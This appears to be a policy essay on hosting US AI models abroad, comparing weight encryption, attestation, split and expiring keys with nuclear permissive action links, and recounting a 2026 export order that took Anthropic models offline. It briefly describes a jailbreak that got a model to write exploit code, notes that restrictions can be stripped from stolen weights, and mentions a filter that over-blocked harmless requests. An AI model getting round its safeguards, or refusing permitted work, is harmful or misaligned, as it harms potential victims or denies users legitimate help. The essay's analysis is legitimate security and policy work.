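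Inspectors on site can count the chips, check the staff list and measure how much power the machines draw. From this they can tell how heavily the data centre is being used and whether it has expanded without announcement, but they cannot easily tell what the machines are being used for. A more thorough inspection needs the operator's cooperation and considerable technical skill, as the French agency's long examination of S3NS showed.

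Data centres bring in less tax revenue than one might expect, because governments compete for them by offering tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical American state tax incentives are worth about $338 million to a 100-megawatt site over its life. Finished data centres employ few people, so the host can't count on income taxes to make up the lost revenue.

The host's most valuable gain is bargaining power, which grows once the chips are in place. By the same study's figures, a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE might earn nearly $400 million a month. A host that can interrupt that income has leverage if Washington or OpenAI wants to change the terms. Political economists call this pattern the obsolescing bargain and have long seen it with mines and oil wells, where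 a foreign investor is in a strong position until it has invested its money.

AI weakens the pattern because a data centre depends on continued supplies from the investor. A copper mine goes on producing after the company has gone, but a seized data centre would lose its model, its updates and eventually its chips. The threat of seizure is also hard to use more than once, since other companies would stay away afterwards.

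The UAE's money gives it a further advantage. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements there with the government, investment funds and energy companies, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a part in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. A company that needs its host's capital will think carefully before cutting the host off. But the US government, which does not depend on the same investors, could still force it to do so.

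Most hosts will have much less to bargain with. The planned German service, for example, would use 4,000 chips, and Microsoft and OpenAI could lose that business without much harm.

### The strikes of March 2026

In its war with the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

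In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location, which had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran had already attacked during the war.

The Emirati government had begun to rethink its plans soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states. Six people told Reuters that the first phase of the planned 10-square-mile site would go ahead with extra protection, while the rest would probably be split among several places around the country. Officials were considering interceptors against drones and missiles, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

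Spreading the data centres out would make it harder to destroy them all, but it would also put more towns in danger, as dispersing the bombs would in Europe. It would also cost more, because each site needs its own power supply, cooling and air defence. Insurance has also become expensive. One estimate quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf at $5 million, nineteen times what it was before the fighting. In their scenario for a short war, the UAE falls slightly behind the United States as a place to build, and in a longer war it drops to sixth of the ten countries.

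The presence of American companies did not deter Iran from hitting the Gulf, and Iran's threat against Stargate UAE suggests that the American connection made the site a more attractive target. This is weak evidence about whether data centres would deter an attack in peacetime, because it comes from one war in which American forces were already fighting. It is still good evidence that a country that hosts them takes on a physical risk.

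A strike on a data centre does not destroy the model, because the provider has other copies. OpenAI could serve Emirati users from Texas the same afternoon if the cables still worked and it had spare chips. Users who had insisted on local hosting would be the least able to accept that help. A ministry that may not send its files abroad, for example, would have to wait for repairs or change its rules during a war.

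## Whether model weights can be locked as a warhead is

A permissive action link keeps a bomb from arming until someone enters a code. The nearest counterpart for an AI model is encryption. The provider encrypts the weights with a secret key, sends the encrypted file to the host country, and releases the key only to a machine that passes an automatic check. Companies already sell this arrangement. It protects a model well against a curious technician or a thief with a stolen disk, but much less well against a government that owns the building and can work on the machines for months.

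### Weights that only the chip can read

A model cannot answer questions while its weights are encrypted, because a chip has to multiply the real weights by the user's data. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The weights must therefore be readable somewhere in the host's data centre for as long as the model is running.

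Confidential computing keeps that readable copy inside a protected area of the processor, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system and the site's administrators do not have. It also switches off the debugging tools that would let them watch the program run.

AI needs more than this, because the heavy arithmetic happens on separate chips and the weights have to travel to them. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection covers the weights in the main processor, on the links between chips and in the AI chips' own memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), cites figures showing that this kind of protection slows a model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 per cent and one with 70 billion by almost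 nothing.

Nvidia aims this technology at AI companies whose customers refuse to send their data to a cloud. In its guide for these companies, Nvidia writes that the AI company "retains exclusive control of model weights" on the customer's premises but can't see the customer's questions or the model's answers. Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI already use the technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' sites, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

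### One start-up, step by step

Suppose an American provider wants to run a model in a Dutch data centre. It encrypts the weights with a key, K, and sends the encrypted file, which the data centre can store on ordinary disks. It also lists the chips, firmware and exact program it will accept. The steps below condense the twelve in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a guide last updated in June 2026, and add some detail from Pattern Labs and Anthropic on how the key is sent.

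1. The Dutch operator turns on a server and loads the approved program into an enclave.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that would come out differently if anyone had altered a single character.
3. The program requests K from the provider's key service, which replies with a random number that it will not use again.
4. Inside the enclave, the program creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting. The processor and the AI chips sign reports covering the fingerprint, their security settings, the random number and the temporary public key.
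5. The key service checks the signatures, compares the reports with its list of approved machines and programs, and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts K with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the enclave holds the private key that can decrypt it.
7. The program uses K to decrypt the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the AI chips and starts answering requests.

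All of these messages pass through the Dutch operator's network, but the operator cannot read K or the weights. The check in steps 4 and 5 is called remote attestation. If someone had changed the program to copy the weights to a disk, the fingerprint would be wrong and the key service would not release the key. Nobody could reuse an old report from a machine that had passed, because the report would contain an old random number.

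Attestation confirms that the approved program is running, but it doesn't show whether that program is safe. A program written by the provider alone might send Dutch data abroad, and one written by the host might leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest that every party read the source code and compile it independently. If the process is fully repeatable, their results should match bit for bit. In its *Trust & Threat Model*, Nvidia expects most customers to settle for signed software and agreed rules, and reserves source review for the most sensitive cases, which would presumably include a defence ministry.

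### Who holds the key

A code lock on a bomb gives control to whoever has the code, and K likewise gives control of the weights to whoever can obtain it. The most convenient place for the key service is an account that the provider rents from the cloud company running the data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who took over this account could rewrite the rule for releasing K and then decrypt the weights. The cloud company could do the same.

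The provider can instead run the key service on its own machines, for example in California. This keeps the cloud company from handling the keys, but the model can't start without an international connection, and the provider has to build a secure key service itself, which is difficult.

The enclave can also create K itself and never release it. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recommended this in 2024 for models that need protection from state-backed thieves. It is the safest choice against theft, but it leaves the leader with no key to withhold, so the leader's veto depends on whatever rules the enclave's program contains.

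### Splitting the key in two

In the Dutch example, the provider alone decides whether to release K. To give the host a key as well, the two sides can split K using XOR, which compares two bit strings position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

Take a very short key, K = 1011. Someone picks a random string of the same length, K1 = 0110, and gives it to the provider. The host gets K2 = K XOR K1, which is 1101. Combining the two shares gives back the key:

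| | Bits |
|---|---|
| K1, the provider's share | 0110 |
| K2, the host's share | 1101 |
| K = K1 XOR K2 | **1011** |

The host cannot work out K from 1101. It doesn't know K1, and every possible K1 would give a different key:

| If K1 were | K would be |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 |
| 0110 | 1011 |
| 1010 | 0111 |
| 1111 | 0010 |

K1 has sixteen possible values, all equally likely, so all sixteen values of K are equally likely too. The host therefore learns nothing about K from its share, and the same reasoning applies to the provider. With four bits, the host could try all sixteen keys, but a typical real key has 256 bits, and the number of possible keys has 78 digits.

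To start the model, each party independently checks the enclave's report and then sends its share to the enclave, which combines the two. If the provider refuses, the enclave has only 1101. The host could make up a replacement for K1, say 0000, but the result would be 1101 instead of 1011, and decrypting the weights with the wrong key produces noise. If the host refuses, the enclave has only 0110, and the provider can't decrypt the weights either. Starting the model therefore requires both parties to agree, which is dual-key control in the strict sense, as with the Thor missiles in Britain.

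This works only if the shares are combined inside the enclave and nobody has kept K. The provider could easily have kept it, since it encrypted the weights. Even if the provider deletes K, it still has the original weights and can encrypt a new copy with a key that it alone controls. The host would then have to refuse to load the new copy, which it can do as long as it runs the machines.

The two vetoes are also unequal, although the arithmetic doesn't show it. The provider can deprive the host of the model altogether by withholding K1. If the host withholds K2, it stops only the copy in one building, and the provider can still run the same model in Texas. Italy's veto at Ghedi has the same limit.

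K2 gives the host more precise control than switching off the electricity, which it can already do. The host can release K2 only to a version of the program that its own experts have inspected, so the provider can't change the software without asking the host. The host can also destroy K2 if an invading army approaches, so that the copy in the building stays unreadable even to someone who later steals the provider's share.

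### Keys that expire

A split key controls only whether the model can start. Once the enclave has the full key in its memory, the model can keep running until someone restarts the machine, which might be months later. Nuclear sharing has the same gap, because no American could physically stop an allied pilot who had taken off with an unlocked bomb.

Time-limited keys close this gap for AI. The enclave's program receives permission to run for a fixed period. If no new permission arrives before that period ends, the program stops the model and erases K and the readable weights.

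Suppose the permission lasts 24 hours and the provider renews it every day at noon. On Tuesday afternoon Washington orders the provider to stop. The Dutch ministries using the model notice nothing that day. At noon on Wednesday the model stops answering, and the operator can't restart it because the key service no longer releases the key. The host still has the building, the chips, its own documents and an encrypted file that it cannot read. It can probably load an open-weight model the same afternoon if it has prepared one; otherwise its staff go back to working without a model.

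Operators should expect such refusals even without a political dispute. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells them to prepare for expired or revoked verification data, a failed key service and the "emergency disablement of key release".

The length of the permission sets both how quickly the leader can stop the model and how long the host can manage without a connection. With a one-hour permission, the leader can stop a misused model within the hour, but a hospital's model also stops within the hour if a ship's anchor cuts a cable. A 90-day permission protects the hospital from almost any technical fault, but the leader may have to wait up to three months for a misused model to stop. A short permission also conflicts with a suggestion from Pattern Labs and Anthropic for especially risky models, which is to keep the key service disconnected except when a machine needs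 to decrypt the weights.

A leader could reassure a host by granting permission to run the model for a long period, such as a year, with no way to cancel it early. The coded locks on the bombs in Europe give hosts no such assurance.

The program enforces the expiry, but K itself never stops working, so anyone who had copied K out of the enclave could use it for as long as they kept the encrypted file. The program also needs a reliable clock, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the requirements for any guarantee that depends on time. A host that controlled the clock could stop it and prevent the expiry.

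### A copied model is not missing

If someone stole a bomb from Volkel, the next inspection would find it missing, and the United States could start looking for it. Copying a model leaves the original in place and the model keeps working, so the provider may not find out for years, if ever.

A lock on a stolen bomb mainly gives people time to recover it. Nobody can be confident of recovering every copy of a stolen file, because the thief may have made more. A lock on weights therefore has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing. For an ordinary commercial model, that might be two or three years, after which newer models make it much less attractive. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would stay dangerous for longer.

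An encrypted copy is a risk too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe thieves who "harvest now, decrypt later", storing the file until someone leaks the key or finds a way to break the encryption. In a hosted deployment, the host doesn't need to steal the file, because the provider delivered it.

The number of locks also puts the leader at a disadvantage. A thief who defeats the lock on one B61 has one bomb, and the other bombs in the vaults are as secure as before. A large data centre has hundreds or thousands of servers, and many of them may hold the same weights. Aarne and Petrie point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that compromising a single device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

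Someone who steals the weights may get a less restricted model than the host was supposed to have. Many of a model's restrictions, such as its refusal to help with weapons, are part of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have removed such restrictions with fairly little extra training while keeping the model's abilities. A host that used the model only through the enclave could not remove them.

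### Machines in the host's hands

Allied crews would handle a live bomb only after release, but in a hosted deployment the host's engineers may replace parts, move servers and repair cooling pipes every week. Even where the provider's staff run the data hall, as seems to be the plan at Stargate UAE, the host controls the site and could take over the hall.

Current chip protections are not strong enough to stop a determined owner. Nvidia states in its guide that the design does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing and power use. Gekker and colleagues write that today's enclaves give some protection but were not designed to withstand a very skilled, persistent attacker. Even the best of these systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

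*AI Security Priorities* has several authors from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security testing to AI companies and would benefit if those companies worried more. But Nvidia, which has the opposite interest, describes the same limit. Since 2025, academic researchers with physical access have also defeated the protections on current, fully updated server processors in the laboratory, including the signed reports that attestation relies on. The weakness in the reports is the most serious for a leader, because if a host could forge them, the provider would send K with no reason to suspect anything.

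In 1962 Jerome Wiesner gave President Kennedy four purposes for a warhead lock, which are a useful standard for judging chip protections. These protections would very probably stop a single rogue administrator, and they give the leader a reasonable claim to be in control. They would probably also hold through a short crisis, because an unprepared host would need time to defeat them. They don't make captured machines safe, but Wiesner didn't promise that for warheads either.

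The host's veto, by contrast, needs no cryptography. Nvidia's guide says that whoever runs the site can "power the box off, block the network, or refuse to launch" the program, and that confidential computing does not prevent this.

### A lock that opens every day

A warhead provides most of its value to an alliance without being used, so its lock can stay shut for decades. In peacetime, the host would not notice if the United States changed the code. But a model is valuable only while it runs, so the key that decrypts its weights is in the machine's memory during nearly every working hour. The lock has to protect the weights while the model uses them, which is harder than protecting a weapon in a vault.

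Constant use helps the leader because engineers would probably find many faults in the lock quickly. A faulty lock on a model would stop a service that people use, or fail one of its regular checks. Bruce Blair's story of the "00000000" unlock code is believable partly because no one had to launch the missiles, so a useless lock could go unnoticed. But the engineers would also be under pressure to avoid interruptions. After two or three outages, somebody will propose permissions that last longer or a spare key in a local safe. NATO's commanders kept live bombs on alert aircraft for a similar reason.

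A host could also use a model's answers to copy it. In distillation, someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but whoever trained it holds its weights and can run it without anyone else's key. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses of AI. No lock on the original's weights can solve it, because the host is supposed to receive the answers.

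Suggested defences against distillation include giving less detail with each answer, adding a little random noise, and watching for patterns of questions that look like copying. In Nvidia's design, however, the provider cannot see the questions. A provider that wants to catch distillation must either reduce the host's privacy or have the enclave's program watch for it and report only a warning. The host would have to agree to either, and a defence ministry might reasonably object even to the warning.

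### Sharing the lock

A host that depends on a lock will want to know how it works, but the leader may hesitate to explain. The United States has faced this problem with nuclear safety technology. In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States cooperated on such technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and cases in which cooperation failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that Ding found the complexity of the technology and the level of trust between the two sides to be important conditions.

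Sharing information about the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. With warhead locks, for example, one government can easily tell another that a bomb should need a code, but helping to build the code into a particular warhead means discussing how that warhead works, which neither side wants to do with a rival.

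Ding's findings are fairly discouraging for proposals of "permissive action links for AI". The general method is already public, since Nvidia publishes its start-up sequence. The difficult parts are inside the chips, and their details are commercial secrets. An expert who learns enough to judge whether a chip resists tampering has probably also learned where to attack it. The leader therefore has a reason to limit the host's inspection of the lock, which gives the host a reason to distrust it.

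The cases Ding studied involved rivals, so the problem should be easier among NATO members, which already share a good deal of classified information. It would be harder with a host outside the alliance, such as the UAE.

Hatz also lists common objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, including that AI has many civilian uses, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, current locks are weak against a host that owns the machines.

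### Hardware that enforces agreed rules

Engineers have proposed two kinds of hardware that would come closer to a warhead lock. Gekker and colleagues describe one, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request, so an attacker would have far fewer ways to break in. They hope to keep the loss of performance below about 10 per cent.

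Nobody can install such a lock yet. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance that could stop a major state would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years away. FIPS 140-3, the existing standard for secure hardware, was not written with such attackers explicitly in mind.

The other proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would control the chip itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. The second chip could sign statements about what the AI chip has done and enforce rules, for example by preventing the AI chip from running without a valid licence.

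If anyone tampered with the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside. The tamper response could also burn out microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never worked again. The designers keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This would matter to a host because the leader could not destroy the host's chips from abroad.

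Encrypting a model's weights does not stop a government that seizes a data centre from running an open-weight model on the chips there. If the chips worked only under licence, the government could run nothing on them once the licence ended, unless it defeated the enclosures.

Aarne and Petrie expect that governments would not trust commercial designs for such a device, because chip companies rush new products to market and plan for less capable attackers. An open design reviewed by experts from many countries would be better, though suspicious governments might insist on designing a new one together. Sealed enclosures are the hardest part to agree on, since engineers have no established way to prove that one is secure.

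If two blocs could not cooperate at all, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A hidden flaw in one would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. Aarne and Petrie think an increase in the extra cost from about 5 to 10 per cent would be tolerable.

They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine one device in a thousand and an attacker has slipped 1,000 altered ones into production, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. That would discourage large-scale cheating. But one altered device may be enough to steal a model, and the chance of catching a single device is only 0.1 per cent. Factory tests also cannot detect anything a host does to a device after delivery.

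Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the whole system could develop fairly quickly, but a very high degree of assurance would take longer. The data halls now opening in Abu Dhabi may well run on ordinary chips until those chips are first replaced.

For a host, licensed chips might be worse than locked weights. If a provider withholds K, the host can fall back on another model, but it can't run that one either if a leader withholds the chip licence. Aarne and Petrie see this danger between rival blocs. They would consider letting one bloc build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, but not the guarantee processors, because the builder could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways. A host that accepted American chips with an American guarantee processor would take that risk, which it could reduce by insisting on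 a second processor that it had built or chosen itself.

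## What happened when the leader withdrew access in June 2026

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable AI models worldwide for two weeks or more. The government had legal power over the company that ran the models, so it did not need a lock on the weights or the chips. Users reached both models over a network, so they lost API access rather than a hosted deployment. This is still the clearest case so far of a leader withdrawing advanced AI from its allies, and the government could use the same legal tool against a hosted model.

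### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that defend important software.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

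At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

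The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it gave users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders could check it fairly easily. The New York Times later reported that some of the officials involved had come to believe the document that caused the alarm was misleading.

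Some observers suspected that the Trump administration held a grudge against Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter. It exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos. Reuters reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the organisations that regained access were American.

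Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models. When the order ended, Anthropic was still negotiating its foreign partners' access to Mythos, so allied cyber defenders had waited longer than American ones for a model meant for defence.

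### A licence to answer a question

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments, and it takes effect at once. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Anthropic letter instead applied to every foreign person in the world.

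The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power under a 2018 statute to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is hard to apply to users such as a hospital in Rotterdam.

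The most novel step was to treat the use of a running model as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Fable users send questions and get answers, but never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a "release" of the model's technology.

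The government's best reply is probably that a rival could copy the model by distillation. But the same essay points out that, under the rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

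On 18 June, four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the order ended a week later, leaving a court little time to rule on whether access is an export.

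The letter also covered transfers within a foreign country. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines such a transfer as a change in an item's "end use or end user" inside one country. If a Dutch ministry held a copy of a controlled model and let a Dutch hospital start using it, that would count as a transfer. American export law can therefore still apply to a model after it has left the United States.

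### What hosting would have changed

If Fable had been running in a Dutch data centre on 12 June, Anthropic's legal duty to comply with the June order would have been at least as strong as it was in reality. Sending weights to the Netherlands is an export in the ordinary sense, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law. A host that insists on having the model on its own soil therefore loses the best legal argument against the order, which is that nothing had been exported.

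The host could still have argued that the order did not cover continued use of a copy that had arrived before it. A ministry that kept using the model as before would not be a new end user, so under the wording of the definition there would be no transfer. But the letter also treated access itself as needing a licence, and an American company would be unlikely to risk penalties by relying on the narrower reading. Any update to the model would be a new export.

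An is-informed letter binds the company that receives it. If Anthropic's own staff had been running the Dutch site, they would have had to stop. A Dutch operator without a letter would have been in a less certain position. But BIS could presumably have written to it too, and it would have needed American parts and software later.

Whether anyone could have carried out the order is a separate matter, and depends on who ran the software and held the keys.

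| Arrangement on 12 June | Who could have stopped the model from abroad | What Dutch users would have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| API access, as happened | Anthropic | Loss within hours |
| Hosted, with Anthropic running the software | Anthropic | Loss within hours |
| Hosted, with a key that expires every 24 hours | Anthropic, by not renewing it | Loss within a day |
| Hosted, with a key that expires every 90 days | Anthropic, but slowly | Probably nothing |
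| Hosted and disconnected, with the keys on site | Nobody | No updates |

A 90-day key would have had a one-in-five chance of coming up for renewal during the 18 days. A disconnected site would have kept running throughout.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting on French soil might help France negotiate with Washington but would not prevent a cutoff. This is right about sites that American companies operate, which is how most hosted AI seems likely to work, but too pessimistic about disconnected systems. However, a government that forbade foreigners even to query Fable three days after its release would hardly have let anyone ship the weights to a site it couldn't reach. The leader is therefore least likely to allow disconnected hosting, the host's best protection against a cutoff, for the models that worry it most.

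Hosting could also have made it easier to cut off the Netherlands alone. Anthropic shut out Americans in June because it couldn't separate them from foreigners. If a data centre had served only Dutch ministries, the company could have closed it and kept serving all its American customers. Those customers were losing work in June and had every reason to press for a quick solution. If the Netherlands had lost access alone, it would not have had the benefit of that pressure. Washington could also have exempted the Dutch site more easily, had it wanted to, because Anthropic would have known exactly who was using it.

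### A kill switch, or a recall

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He led talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to the most advanced American models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the meeting that access was in both sides' interest (The National, 2026).

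Many European politicians called the order a kill switch. The European Commission had been preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals, yet the order treated Europeans like everyone else. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Many European governments already doubted American nuclear promises, so they were unlikely to give Washington the benefit of the doubt.

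Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the administration wanted the models offline for everybody. It reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When that failed, it had no quick legal way to ban domestic use, so it used export controls, which can only distinguish between Americans and foreigners. In his view, the nationality rule came from the legal tool, and those who saw it as a plan to deprive Europe misread it.

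This argument is persuasive about the government's motive on 12 June, since a government trying to favour Americans would have had little reason to accept a worldwide shutdown. It fits less well with the exemption of 26 June, which restored Mythos to American organisations first. Christakis also concedes to the critics that the order kept out a French engineer defending a power grid but did nothing about an American criminal, and that Washington gave its allies no notice.

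Rozenshtein, an American law professor, found the government's legal authority plausible, at least before the letter became public, but objected that there were no standards for when to use it and no process for contesting it. He argues that Congress should set the rules if Washington means to switch leading models on and off as national security assets. His objection is more useful to a host than the argument about motives. A Dutch ministry can't do much about an American president's intentions, but it could plan around a rule that specified what triggers a cutoff, how long one lasts and who can appeal.

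In the Athens guidelines, Washington loosely promised to consult its allies about nuclear weapons, but it had apparently made them no similar promise about withdrawing an AI model.

### Allied access since July

The US government has made several decisions on access since the order ended, but none appears to guarantee that an ally will keep access to a model it relies on. A White House programme lets "trusted partners" use the most advanced models before their public release, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that many companies are unsure about the programme.

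Britain had a narrower problem. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to new ones before release. It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Early access helps British officials learn what a new model can do, but it doesn't give a British hospital any right to use the model. The reversal shows how easily the policy can change, even towards one of the closest American allies. NATO gains from its new access to OpenAI's best cybersecurity AI, but that access depends on the company's offer.

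The most formal step came on 16 November, when ten states announced the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. A South Korean news article, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign the following week. The signatories promised to do more to stop adversaries from stealing or illegally acquiring sensitive AI technology and agreed to set up working groups.

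The hosts have agreed to help protect American AI, but the published accounts mention no promise that they can keep using it. Hosts that have American data centres might reasonably ask for such a promise in return.

### Notice periods and guarantees

Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle-sized powers should buy AI, separates three risks. A supplier may raise prices or provide a weaker version, move scarce computing power to other customers or its own research, or cut a country off altogether. The June 2026 withdrawal was a cutoff, though it was brief and affected only two models.

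| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supply contract with a company | Gouging, some pinching | A long commitment in a fast-changing market |
| Guarantee from the US government | A sudden cutoff, some pinching | Concessions by the host, less freedom for Washington |
| Several suppliers | Gouging, some pinching, the loss of one company's models | Duplicate contracts, software that works with any model |
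| Open-weight model kept ready | A complete cutoff, with weaker AI | Chips and trained staff |
| AI latency | A long cutoff | Permanent laboratories, data and shared computing |

A contract with Anthropic alone would not have protected allies' access in June. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts that the EU had just negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Within days, a US government order barred Anthropic from honoring that agreement. Allied businesses and governments had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

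A useful guarantee therefore has to come from Washington. If the United States had owed its allies 30 days' notice, the June order would have ended before it took effect. But no government will promise to leave a tool it considers dangerous in use for a month. Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies, and the June order would have fallen under it because officials believed, rightly or wrongly, that the tool was dangerous.

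Advance notice is more realistic for a short list of users that the United States has already vetted, such as a national cybersecurity agency. The exemption of 26 June shows that officials can draw up such a list within two weeks. The list would become a guarantee only if they gave up the right to change it at any time, perhaps by promising a month's warning before removing anyone. A key that the provider can't cancel early would help enforce this promise technically.

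Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover both public bodies and private companies. He thinks a technology deal between Britain and the United States came closest, but it has stalled. He also worries that Washington will use AI supply to extract concessions in other areas, so a host needs something to bargain with. Nine days before the order, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that siding with the United States or China would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

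### Several suppliers

A second supplier is the obvious protection against price rises, and it would have helped in June too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so an office that could switch models quickly would have lost little ordinary work. The host has to prepare for this in advance by building its software to work with any model and practising the switch. Buying computing from several places, such as Norway, the Gulf and the host's own territory, also makes it harder for any one supplier to put pressure on the host.

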